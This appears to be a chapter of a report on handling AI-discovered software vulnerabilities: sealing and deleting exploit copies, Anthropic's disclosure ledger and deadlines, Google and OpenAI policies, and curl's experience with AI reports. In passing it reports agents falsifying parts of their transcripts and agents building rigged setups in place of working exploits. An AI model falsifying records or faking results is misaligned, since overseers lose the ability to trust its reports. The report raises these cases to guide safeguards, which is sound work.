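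A hash is a short digest calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. The company can use it to show that the sealed copy has not changed and to find identical copies elsewhere. (Anthropic publishes commitment hashes in advance for a related purpose.) The company cannot use a hash to find paraphrases or to show that a file was genuine before it was hashed.

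The reply works well for retesting if the sealed package is complete. A damaged image alone may be useless a year later if nobody knows which version of Quillpix it crashed or how the company built that version. AIxCC's format handled this by storing the input with the harness name and build settings. Daniel should seal the same information, along with the result a tester should expect.

An ordinary program should run the retest. If an agent does it, the image enters a new context window and a new set of provider logs, and the 30-day wait begins again.

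A sealed PoC is not nearly enough to investigate an agent's conduct. Wijk and colleagues relied on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct the July 2026 incident, and their data still missed some of the activity. The exploits alone would not have shown why the agents acted as they did or how they divided the work.

The dates of that investigation are another reason not to delete transcripts too soon. The three investigators last visited OpenAI on 15 and 16 August to examine a fuller set of transcripts, more than a month after the period they were studying ended on 13 July. A company that automatically deleted transcripts after 30 days would have had none left from that period.

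The company has to seal the transcript as well as the PoC. It can keep a redacted copy of the transcript for everyday use, with the PoC script replaced by its hash. An engineer reading the copy can see when the agent ran the script and what happened next, and an investigator can match the hash to the sealed file. Someone also has to remove passages from the copy in which the agent explains the method, because automatic redaction may miss them.

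Software outside the agent's control should save the transcript and calculate its hash during the session. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. A hash calculated after the falsification would only have shown that the false version had not changed since it was hashed.

Before deleting anything, Ruth should record where each copy was, when it appeared and who could read it, because the locations can be evidence too. If she finds a copy somewhere the agent should not have been able to reach, she should stop the clean-up, restrict access and call in investigators. Chandramouli and Hibbard also strongly advise checking privacy and record-keeping duties before erasing data. They write mainly for US federal agencies, but a private company facing a lawsuit may have similar duties.

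With these additions, the reply mostly answers the objection. The company still has to keep a working exploit for some months, and investigators who start after the expiry date will have only the redacted record. Keeping the exploit longer would help them, but it would also extend the period in which the exploit could leak.

### A close-out record for Quillpix

Ruth's close-out record begins with the CVE, Daniel's name as custodian, and the hashes of the sealed files. Day 0 is the day she sent the finding to the maintainer. The new version of Quillpix came out on day 60, and the company's photo service passed its retest on day 65. Ruth filled in the last column on day 66.

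| Copy | Action | Day | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window and summary | Ended the session and blocked its history from reuse | 0 | Read the starting text of a new session | Closed |
| Agent memory | Deleted two notes, one of them a paraphrase | 0 | Ran six similarity searches | Closed |
| Sandbox disk and three snapshots | Destroyed their shared encryption key | 0 | Tried to open a snapshot | Closed |
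| Shared results folder | Deleted the script and both images | 0 | Searched for their hashes | Closed on day 30, when the last backup expired |
| Tool logs | Replaced the script with its hash and removed the agent's explanation of it | 1 | An engineer read the redacted log | Closed |
| Ruth's test machine and sent mail | Wiped the machine and deleted the message | 1 | A colleague searched both | Closed |
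| Ticket | Replaced the attachment with a link | 1 | Searched for notification emails | Closed |
| Source code and build cache | None needed | 1 | Searched the history and cache for the hashes | No copy found |
| Training data | Excluded the transcript from the company's training set | 1 | The data team confirmed the exclusion | Closed |
| Model provider's logs | None possible | 30 | Relied on the provider's terms | Presumed deleted, but unverified |
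| Crashing image, old Quillpix version and build settings | Sealed for retesting | 0 | Access log shows one use, on day 65 | Open until day 95 |
| Script, second image and full transcript | Sealed for investigators | 0 | Access log shows no use | Open until day 95 |
| Maintainer's copy and regression test | Asked the maintainer to publish only the crashing image | 60 | The maintainer agreed | Outside the company's control |

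On day 95 Daniel will destroy the keys to the two sealed packages and add the date to the record. The company will keep the record and the access log, which contain the hashes but no exploit code.

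## Anthropic's disclosure programme: human review, deadlines and a public ledger

Ruth's company had one flaw to report to one maintainer. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects, and its Claude models were producing new candidates several times faster than the company could report them. Anthropic publishes its running totals, a disclosure policy with firm deadlines, and a ledger that locks in the contents of each finding before outsiders can read them. This makes its programme easier to examine and criticise than most.

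### From candidate to patch

A candidate enters the count as soon as Claude produces a distinct crash or suspects a flaw. Anthropic sends some candidates to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, judge whether it is real and how severe, and write the report for the maintainer. It sends others directly to maintainers without that independent check, in some cases because the maintainers have asked for unreviewed findings.

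| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Findings | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Includes everything that nobody has checked |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed by the firm | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after a firm's review | 1,862 | |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | May include false positives |
| Reported in total | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer replied |
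| Patched | 629 | The maintainer released a fix, which users may not have installed |

These appear to be the latest figures, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still cited 5,087 reports and 629 patches on 30 November.

The table suggests a second bottleneck after human triage, which Anthropic calls the step that limits its pace. The firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports went out by that route. Some of the other 4,147 will be bugs that someone else had already reported, but many are real bugs that Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report. For each of those, a firm has reproduced a flaw that the maintainer doesn't know about, and Anthropic and the firm may both hold a PoC. Neither can start the kind of clean-up Ruth began on day 0, because the hand-off has not happened.

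Anthropic calls the 94.2% its true positive rate. A finding counts as a true positive if the firm judged the bug to be real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A maintainer might decline because the bug falls outside what the project promises to protect against, like the exceptions in Apache POI, or because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. So the rate measures how often the bugs Claude describes are real, which is an easier standard to meet than telling a maintainer something new and useful. It also covers only findings that a firm reviewed, and Anthropic prioritises those rated critical or high, so it can't be extended to the direct reports or to the 31,590 candidates that no firm has seen. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

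The rise in the rate is also a little odd. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that 5,008 findings had been reviewed and 4,576 confirmed as of 26 August, or 91.4%. Since then the reviewed total has grown by 1,368 and the confirmed total by 1,433. New reviews alone cannot add more to the confirmed total than to the reviewed total, so either the firms changed their verdict on some older findings or Anthropic removed some rejected ones from the count. There may be a good reason for either, but the dashboard's notes on the update do not give one. Until they do, the higher rate is poor evidence that Claude has become more accurate.

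Three other totals fell between the updates of 2 October and 2 November: findings reported, findings acknowledged and findings reported directly. Anthropic explains that many of its reports duplicated others of its own, so it stopped counting the duplicates, along with some findings it had withdrawn. The correction was probably large. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk, and the November count of direct reports is 3,225. The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, which would explain most of the drop. The new totals are more accurate, but maintainers had already spent time reading the duplicates. OpenAI, by contrast, paused its internal routing until it could catch duplicates before they reached anyone.

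### How the ledger seals a finding

Anthropic wants to show later what it knew about a flaw, without revealing the flaw while it is unfixed. So it writes the details down, publishes a hash of the document, and keeps the document itself private until the disclosure window closes. If Anthropic changed the document after publishing the hash, the two would no longer match.

The document that Anthropic hashes has these fields:

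- the finding's identifier, its title and the time someone created the record
- the project, the exact version of the source code, and the location of the flaw in it
- the bug class, a description, technical details and the steps to reproduce the flaw
- the discovery time and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm
- a SHA-256 digest of the PoC.

If Anthropic does not know a value, or chooses not to commit to it, the field holds "null". The document is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, with its keys sorted and no spaces between elements. Anthropic then calculates a SHA-3-512 hash of the whole document and puts the hash in the ledger. The formatting rules are needed because a single extra space would change the hash. SHA-256 and SHA-3-512 are both standard hash functions.

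Anthropic doesn't explain why the document includes only a digest of the PoC, but this lets it publish the document while withholding the PoC. Anyone who wants to check a hash needs the complete document, so everything in it must eventually become public. If the PoC were included, Anthropic could not prove anything about the finding without publishing a working exploit. The maintainer, who may have received the PoC privately, can calculate its SHA-256 digest and confirm that it is the file Anthropic committed to.

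This gives limited protection, because the document includes the full reproduction steps. For a simple flaw, a competent reader could rebuild the PoC from them. The digest helps most when the PoC does much more than the steps describe, as with the second Quillpix image, which ran a command.

Suppose Claude had found the Quillpix flaw. Before Anthropic reported it to the maintainer, the ledger would show only the hash and a commitment date. After the report, the entry would also show the discovery date, the severity ratings and the status "disclosed". This status means that Anthropic has told the maintainer, which matches the ISO definition of disclosure, but the public still could not tell which project was affected. Anthropic would reveal the name Quillpix, the bug class and the finding's identifier only when the disclosure window closed. The identifier would then link to a page about the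 finding, called a finding card.

To verify an entry, a reader downloads the JSON document from the card, calculates its SHA-3-512 hash with any standard tool, and compares the result with the hash in the ledger. If a firm has changed its severity rating since Anthropic sealed the document, the card shows both the new rating and the sealed one, and the hash still matches.

Because Anthropic uses one hash for the whole document, readers cannot verify any field until every field is public. They have to take early details, such as the project and bug class, on trust until the reproduction steps are public too. Anthropic could have hashed each field separately, with a random value added to each so that nobody could guess the short ones. Readers could then have verified each field as it was revealed.

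### What a matching hash proves

A match proves that Anthropic had this exact text by the time the hash became public. This rules out some kinds of cheating, such as waiting for a maintainer to fix a flaw, then writing a description of it and claiming to have sealed that description months earlier.

Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records and says it can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it, so the ledger does not prove that date. Independent evidence requires a copy of the ledger saved at the time, but Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, points out that after its launch on 22 May the ledger had no update until about the start of September. The public evidence for a June finding may therefore date from two months after the commitment date listed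 beside it. Garrity, who follows the programme for the vulnerability intelligence company VulnCheck, also found that a finding's stated reveal date was not always the day it appeared. Anthropic could largely fix the problem with commitment dates by publishing new hashes every day, since a hash reveals nothing about the finding.

A match also does not show that the flaw is real, that its severity rating is correct, or that Claude found it without help. Evidence for those points has to come from the firm, the maintainer's patch or a reader who follows the reproduction steps.

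The ledger also can't show what Anthropic left out. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November, so more than 30,000 candidates had no public commitment, and Anthropic could abandon any of them without any public record. But Anthropic promises never to remove a hash once it is in the ledger, and anyone with an old copy can check that promise. This guards against committing to many findings and later revealing only the correct ones, because the unrevealed entries stay visible. The ledger labels 419 entries "withdrawn". If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, though, outsiders see only the hash and the date, so they can't tell a mistaken report from one that Anthropic edited and committed again under a new hash.

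Each dashboard snapshot has its own checksum, which ties the figures on the page to a data file. Readers can use it to detect later changes to the totals, but not to check whether Anthropic counted correctly.

### The deadlines from January 2027

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic shortened its disclosure windows. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons: models can now help write fixes, and different models are increasingly likely to find the same bug. A 90-day window made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months, but Anthropic no longer expects that. It says it is seeing more of these repeat discoveries but gives no figures.

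The new periods apply to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Take a critical flaw that it reports on Monday 4 January:

| Event | Under the old periods | Under the new periods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator if the maintainer has not replied | 3 February | 19 January |
| Anthropic publishes details if there is no patch | 4 April | 3 February |
| The same, if the maintainer is making progress and gets a 14-day extension | 18 April | 17 February |
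| Anthropic publishes full technical details if the maintainer releases a patch on 20 January | 6 March | 19 February |
| Target date if attackers are already using the flaw | 11 January | 11 January |

For a medium- or low-severity flaw, the disclosure date would be 18 February if there were no patch, because those flaws get 45 days. An exploited flaw can get seven more days if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for them.

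The policy behind the row for the patch is ambiguous. Anthropic promises to share details publicly after 30 days or when a patch comes out, "whichever comes first", which in this example means 20 January. The policy also says that Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, called the same two sentences contradictory in June, when the periods were 90 and 45 days. They probably describe two separate publications. Anthropic could announce on 20 January that Quillpix had a critical flaw and that users should update, then explain on 19 February how the flaw works. But the finding card comes with the complete sealed document, including the reproduction steps. If Anthropic keeps to the 30 days, it has to hold the card back until 19 February or publish it first without the document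 that makes it verifiable. The policy would be clearer if it specified what Anthropic publishes on each date.

Patching before the deadline makes a large difference to the maintainer's users. If the maintainer releases a patch on 2 February, a day before the deadline, the full details normally stay private until 4 March, but if the patch is a day late, the details are published before it is released. This gives maintainers a strong incentive to finish on time, but may also lead them to rush. The wrong patches that passed every automatic test in AIxCC suggest that rushing is a real risk. The 14-day extension helps, but only maintainers who are in touch with Anthropic can ask for it.

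The shorter escalation period affects coordinators such as CERT/CC most. A coordinator used to have up to 60 days between hearing about an unresponsive maintainer and the publication date, but now has 15 for a critical flaw. Coordinators may also receive many more such cases. On 2 November, 1,452 reports (29% of the total) had no reply. Some of those were only days old, and maintainers sometimes fix a bug without replying, but even a third of that number would be a lot of work for an outside body to take on at two weeks' notice.

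Maintainers' severity ratings will probably change the deadline more often than one would expect from the close agreement between Claude and the outside firms. Anthropic usually defers to the maintainer's rating. Garrity found in September that, of the findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and maintainers only 51.3%. If that pattern holds, at least two in five such findings would move from the 30-day window to the 45-day one.

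Many reports may have no deadline under this policy, because it excludes AI-discovered findings that no person has reviewed. These include findings from OSS Scanner, the free service described in Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), because projects that sign up receive reports straight from the model. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the announcement does not say which deadline those findings follow. Maintainers have to consult the separate disclosure terms in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*. The exclusion is reasonable, since volunteers shouldn't have to meet a deadline for a report that may be false. But no firm had checked 63% of the findings reported by 2 November before they were sent. If Anthropic's own staff did not review them either, reports like these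 fall outside the new periods, and the 30-day rule covers a smaller part of the programme than its prominence implies.

The rule will probably lead Anthropic to publish some of the flaws it covers before a fix exists. Anthropic's late-August ledger listed about 2,300 findings as reported. Even if all 629 patches in November had been for those older findings, only 27% would have had one after more than nine weeks, though removing duplicates from the older group would raise that share somewhat. To soften the effect, Anthropic promises to include a patch or mitigation where it can, agree a pace with each project before sending a large batch, and negotiate a longer timeline for infrastructure that is hard to update or for flaws in a technical standard. The first 30-day windows close in February, which will show whether these measures are enough.

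### Google's fixed dates

Three days before Anthropic's announcement, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, changed its own disclosure rule for similar reasons. Under the new rule, called "Full X" in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), Project Zero publishes every flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is now 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

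Previously, a vendor that fixed a flaw within 90 days got another 30 days before the details became public (Google Project Zero, 2019). Silvanovich argues that this extra time no longer protects users because attackers can use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. On this view, keeping the report private after a patch only creates a false sense of secrecy.

Anthropic accepts much the same account of what models can do but still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing details. Its position seems defensible, because Silvanovich describes the assumption that attackers exploit flaws instantly as reasonable but imperfect. Some attackers will be slower or less skilled, and published reproduction steps help them most. The wait also leaves defenders with less information for detecting attacks and testing workarounds.

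The two rules differ less in practice than the arguments for them do. If Project Zero reported the same critical flaw on 4 January 2027, while X is still 90, it would publish on 4 April. If the vendor released a patch on 20 January, its users would have 74 days to install it, far more than Anthropic's 30. Under Full 30 they would have 14 days. Project Zero's rule also has no abrupt change at the deadline, since releasing a patch a day earlier gives users exactly one more day.

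The rule does not depend on severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much a flaw harms users, but not whether attackers will find it. That is a little too strong, since attackers presumably search hardest for flaws that give them control, but they can still find flaws with low ratings. Project Zero can also ignore severity more easily than Anthropic can, because it reports only flaws with a substantial security impact.

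A fixed date also saves work. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and it was repeatedly messaging vendors about whether each one counted as fixed. It will still track repairs, but they will not affect the schedule. Anthropic's policy leaves more room for judgement, with extensions, disputes over severity and patches that reset the date. Someone has to handle each of these, and the programme is already short of people.

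The vendors that Project Zero consulted warned that a sudden cut to the deadline could expose users while vendors were still improving their repair process. They also warned that vendors might fix the bugs with the tightest deadlines ahead of more severe ones, or decide that they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero responded by making the change in steps over more than a year. Anthropic went from 90 days to 30 in one step, with about six weeks' notice. It deals largely with open-source maintainers, many of whom have fewer resources than the vendors that raised these concerns.

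Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using, and allows immediate publication if someone else reveals the details. The team will also publish early if the vendor asks. It has granted exceptions to its policy five times in 12 years.

Under a change that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero also publicly names the vendor and product and gives the report date within about a week of reporting a vulnerability. This is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's ledger, which shows severity early and hides the project. Google's version is more useful to companies that depend on the product and want to prepare, but also to attackers, who learn that a search of that product will probably succeed. The risk from attackers mattered less when such a search took an expert months, and Silvanovich's own account of faster discovery is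 a reason to reconsider the practice.

Big Sleep, an AI agent that Project Zero developed with Google DeepMind, joined the 2025 trial of early notices. Silvanovich's announcement covers Project Zero and does not mention Big Sleep, so it is unclear whether the agent's findings now follow Full X. Google has a company-wide policy of publishing after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor releases a fix. A Google spokesperson said in a TechCrunch story, reprinted by Ammon News as *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*, that the agent finds and reproduces each flaw by itself and a human expert checks it before Google reports it.

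### OpenAI's open-ended timeline

OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for disclosing flaws in other people's software, a policy its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls developer-friendly. Like Anthropic, OpenAI expects models to find many more bugs. It reaches the opposite conclusion about deadlines because it expects the bugs to be more complex too, so maintainers may need longer to fix them properly.

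Both predictions can be true. The deadline should depend on how often someone else finds the same flaw during a long wait. OpenAI wrote its explanation in June 2025, when there was less reason to worry about rediscovery. If Anthropic and Google are right about rediscovery, an open-ended embargo now leaves users exposed to a flaw they don't know about and gives the maintainer no date to work towards.

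The policy allows OpenAI to publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the maintainer cannot be reached or has not acted with enough care, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect the public. OpenAI may also contact CERTs or CISA. Maintainers cannot tell from these conditions when OpenAI might publish.

OpenAI's handling rules are more specific than its disclosure dates. A security engineer reviews every finding from an automated system before it leaves the company, and a second engineer reviews anything an engineer found. Reports include reproduction steps or a proof of concept where possible. Where feasible, they also include something like a Docker image, a packaged copy of the software in which the flaw can be triggered. With the image, the maintainer avoids the missing components that OpenAI encountered in its own testing, but the package is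 also more useful to a thief because it needs no setup.

OpenAI sends reports to the project's security address or through GitHub's private reporting, and avoids public issue trackers by default. Inside the company, the correspondence goes through a restricted mailing list, so the number of people who receive a PoC depends on who subscribes. Someone from the disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses the affected software and alerts the relevant teams if it does. That is sensible, although every team told about the flaw must then keep to the embargo. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's sets a date by which the finder must delete its own copies of a PoC, a gap that a close-out record like Ruth's would fill.

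### What Glasswing partners may share

Other organisations also use Anthropic's strongest models to find flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* puts the total at 40 to 50 organisations.

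At first, partners kept their findings inside the programme and passed them to Anthropic. In May, Anthropic began allowing them to share findings with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators and government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure norms. For example, a bank in the programme that finds a flaw in Quillpix can write to the maintainer directly and warn another bank that uses the library.

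The old rule made leaks less likely, but it also kept information from people who could have acted on it. A regulator, for example, cannot ask banks to protect a system against a flaw that nobody may tell it about. The new rule is better for sharing such information and leaves a good deal to each partner's judgement. As The Next Web describes them, the norms include a reasonable time for patching and limits on details that would help someone build an attack, but they don't specify a number of days. Anthropic's own deadlines apply to flaws Anthropic discovers, so they don't determine when a partner should publish.

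The limits on detail matter because Mythos often supplies an exploit along with the finding. In Anthropic's tests, it produced a working exploit on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases. A partner warning another bank should normally send the affected versions and a workaround but leave out the exploit, since the other bank can protect itself without it.

The Next Web reports that critics object to a few dozen large organisations seeing these findings before everyone else. They say the new sharing rules widen that gap and broader access to the model would close it. The complaint has some merit for smaller companies outside the group, but less for open-source maintainers, because partners can now contact them directly.

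### The backlog and VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity at VulnCheck has been the programme's most persistent outside critic. In June he calculated that Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 of its 23,019 candidates in about 60 days and would need about 2.4 years to work through the rest at that pace. Other researchers, or attackers, would find many of the same flaws in the meantime.

The November figures are worse. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic added about 91 candidates a day, while the total reported grew by 21 a day, or 31 if duplicates are included. Even if Claude found nothing new, clearing the remaining candidates would take roughly three to four years. Garrity concedes that many candidates would never survive triage, so the true queue is shorter, but it is still growing.

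VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) goes further and calls the results a staggering failure, but some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. It says Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between September and November, based on the rise in ledger entries marked "fixed" from 202 to 217. Anthropic's dashboard has a separate count of patches, which rose from 421 to 629 over the same period, so the ledger's label seems to lag well behind the repairs. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September and suspected poorly reviewed data. Anthropic should explain the mismatch, but 208 new patches is a better estimate of progress than 15.

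Anthropic's ledger marks a finding "duplicate" if it matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and "withdrawn" if someone else already knew about the bug. The 1,654 duplicates are therefore evidence of poor sorting before the reports went out, which is a fair criticism. They don't support VulnCheck's other claim, that the jump in duplicates proves other people are finding and fixing the bugs first. The true positive rate could also rise while duplicates increased, because a duplicate of a real bug still counts as a true positive.

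Garrity's warning about delay has better evidence behind it. In September he found 18 revealed flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He also cites an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic's claim about rediscovery and Garrity's complaint about the backlog support each other. If a flaw is unlikely to stay private for 90 days after it is reported, it is also unlikely to stay private during the months it may wait to be reported, and no disclosure deadline applies to that wait.

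VulnCheck also notes that only two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic have been exploited, and takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. The number is hard to interpret without the exploitation rate for comparable flaws. Successful disclosure would also keep exploitation low, because maintainers get the chance to fix a flaw before attackers hear of it.

The criticism was right about missed deadlines. In June Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication, with 168 more due to reach it within a month. Anthropic does not seem to have answered VulnCheck by name, but in its November announcement it acknowledged that some critical and high-severity findings were still unpublished after the deadline in its existing policy. It did not say how many, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days. Maintainers notified on 16 November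 have until 16 December. It is unclear from the announcement whether the findings will appear on the dashboard then or only after the new policy takes effect on 1 January.

OSS Scanner is partly a response to the same backlog. It removes the wait for human review by passing that review to maintainers who volunteer for it. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from the service as not being vulnerabilities and had yet to decide on nine more.

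## What maintainers receive: false reports, fake exploits and patches

By mid-November 2026, curl's maintainers had initially assessed all 45 vulnerability reports from OSS Scanner. They confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the flaw the report described.

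Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, considers these reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He may reconsider curl's participation if the findings stay this trivial. Still, 41 of the 45 pointed to something worth fixing, which would have been astonishing for curl a year earlier.

### From invented flaws to a flood of real ones

In May 2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025 (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). Most of these reports were good, though the trouble had started with much worse ones. The maintainers were so worn out that they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*).

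Stenberg first complained about AI-written reports in January 2024. A few days before, someone had reported a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for it) in good English and with a proposed fix. Within nineteen minutes, Stenberg had read the code three times and found nothing wrong. The reporter answered his questions with more made-up claims, and he closed the report that afternoon. He was used to dismissing junk reports at a glance, but this one took longer to reject because it was polished.

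*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025 about a fifth of the year's submissions were "AI slop", the common term for this material, and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four members of a seven-person team each spent half an hour or more on every report. At that rate, the team read about 20 reports for each real vulnerability and spent at least 30 hours on them before anyone started on a fix.

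| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to the end of 2023 | 415 in total | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| OSS Scanner batch, November 2026 | 45 in one email | 11% |

The 11% isn't quite comparable with the earlier rates, because curl has recently raised its bar for calling a flaw a vulnerability at all.

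In October 2026 Stenberg wrote that slop had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. He now finds the reports typically accurate, much too long, and often accompanied by a good reproducer (his word for a PoC). He also finds AI bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, as are human reporters. In May, for instance, a scan with Claude Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that Stenberg says curl already documents, and one was an ordinary bug.

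Reports have improved, but some still describe neither a vulnerability nor a bug. About 43% of reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs. At one report a day, curl would get roughly one vulnerability, three bugs and three reports that were neither each week. Those last three alone would exceed the total number of reports it was getting each week in early 2025.

The best report of the year came from Luna Tong at Anthropic on 15 September. It described a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it, and it included a Docker image in which the maintainers could reproduce the flaw. They confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The fix shipped with 21 others on 14 October, the date given in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). That was 29 days after the report, within the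 30-day window Anthropic will apply from January.

### How curl changed its rules

The first change was to end curl's bug bounty, which closed on 31 January 2026 after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) says the aim was to remove the incentive to submit made-up flaws. AI slop faded soon afterwards, but curl also changed its reporting platform twice in the same few weeks and the models were improving, so it is hard to know how much ending the payments helped. curl was also an unusual case. Figures from HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, showed a sharp rise in reports to curl over the previous year, while reports to Ruby, Node and Rails stayed mostly flat.

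When the bounty ended, curl moved its reports to GitHub's private reporting feature but regretted it within weeks. One of Stenberg's complaints was that GitHub emailed the full text of each report and curl could not turn this off. Any PoC exploit written into a report would therefore also end up in mailboxes and on mail servers. Curl moved its reports back to HackerOne on 1 March.

The July break went well for the maintainers. One report reached Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. When the break ended, he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, though he thought it unlikely. He expects to take another break, which would conflict with short disclosure windows. Under Anthropic's new disclosure periods, a critical flaw reported on 1 July would be due for publication on 31 July, three days before curl's reporting form reopened this year.

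The biggest change took effect on 26 October 2026, when curl began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker and keeping only high and critical ones private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high, so most reports will no longer be handled privately. Stenberg describes the change as a survival measure. He hopes outsiders will help to assess reports and check fixes, and he accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit flaws. He posted the OSS Scanner reports as public issues, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote about them.

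Disclosing many of these flaws before they are fixed seems a reasonable trade-off. Stenberg describes reports that depend on combinations of settings nobody is likely to use, and keeping such a flaw secret protects almost no one. He also says researchers practically never understate severity, which is consistent with Claude's tendency to rate findings higher than maintainers do. Early disclosure is riskier when flaws can be chained together, because the PoC for a medium-rated flaw in the chain is now public before the fix.

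curl also publishes every report once it has dealt with it, valid or not. If Quillpix had the same rule, Ruth should attach only code that she would be content to see on a public web page, which is one more reason to choose the crashing image. But curl usually does not count a crash as a vulnerability unless something worse can follow, so her written explanation of the worse outcome would matter even more than it does for a CVSS score.

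### Why a PoC is not proof by itself

A PoC shows that something happened on one machine, usually one set up by the person who wrote the PoC, so it can be misleading. One example is React2Shell, a December 2025 flaw in React, a widely used library for building websites. The flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and supposed exploits spread online almost at once. Lachlan Davidson, who had discovered the flaw, warned on his website that many were not genuine. They worked only if the site's developer had deliberately given visitors access to a dangerous function, such as one that runs system commands, which makes a site unsafe with or without the React flaw.

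Davidson worried that people would try the fake exploits on their own servers, see them fail and conclude that the servers were safe. Real exploits appeared within days, so anyone who had put off the update for that reason was vulnerable to attack.

People can submit a fake exploit without meaning to deceive anyone. An agent told to produce a working exploit can instead produce a setup in which one works, as Cloudflare's agents did. Four checks catch most of these cases.

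The tester should start with a clean build, meaning the official release of the exact version named in the report, compiled without changes. A blog post on anchor.host describes this process for WordPress plugins. The tester installs that version on a new site, tries the exploit, and drops the finding if nothing happens. Running the PoC against a fixed version also helps. The fake React2Shell exploits would probably still have "worked" there, because updating React does not remove a function that the developer chose to expose.

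The attacker's input also has to reach the faulty code by a route available in normal use, such as an uploaded file or a server's reply. A PoC that calls an internal function directly, with a value no real caller would pass, may prove only that the function doesn't validate its arguments. curl will probably reject a flaw that appears only when an application uses the library in a way its documentation rules out. It also doesn't accept flaws in its test programs as vulnerabilities. One report in Stenberg's 2025 list of slop claimed a buffer overflow in a server used only for curl's tests.

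The configuration is harder to judge. curl excludes debugging modes and experimental features that are off by default, but no clear line separates an unusual setting from an unrealistic one, particularly for software with an estimated thirty billion installations. The tester should list every setting that differs from the default and let the maintainer decide.

Last, someone other than the finder should repeat the test on another machine, using only the written instructions. A message reading "exploit successful" isn't evidence, because the PoC could print it without exploiting anything. For the stronger Quillpix image, one of Ruth's colleagues could put a random phrase in a file on the test machine and check whether the exploit retrieves it. The test should be run in a sandbox with no internet access, since a file that a stranger describes as an exploit may be designed to attack the person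 who runs it.

A flaw may still be real even if its PoC fails these checks. OpenAI found that missing components could make a real flaw look false. A finder with thousands of candidates can reasonably drop those whose PoCs fail, but a company deciding whether to install an update should give a failed PoC no weight.

A working exploit also doesn't establish how severe a flaw is. Tong's exploit was real, but Stenberg rated the flaw high instead of critical because an attack outside the laboratory requires many conditions to hold at once, including memory details that vary between Linux distributions. He thinks an attempt would most likely cause a crash.

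### Does a patch save the maintainer work?

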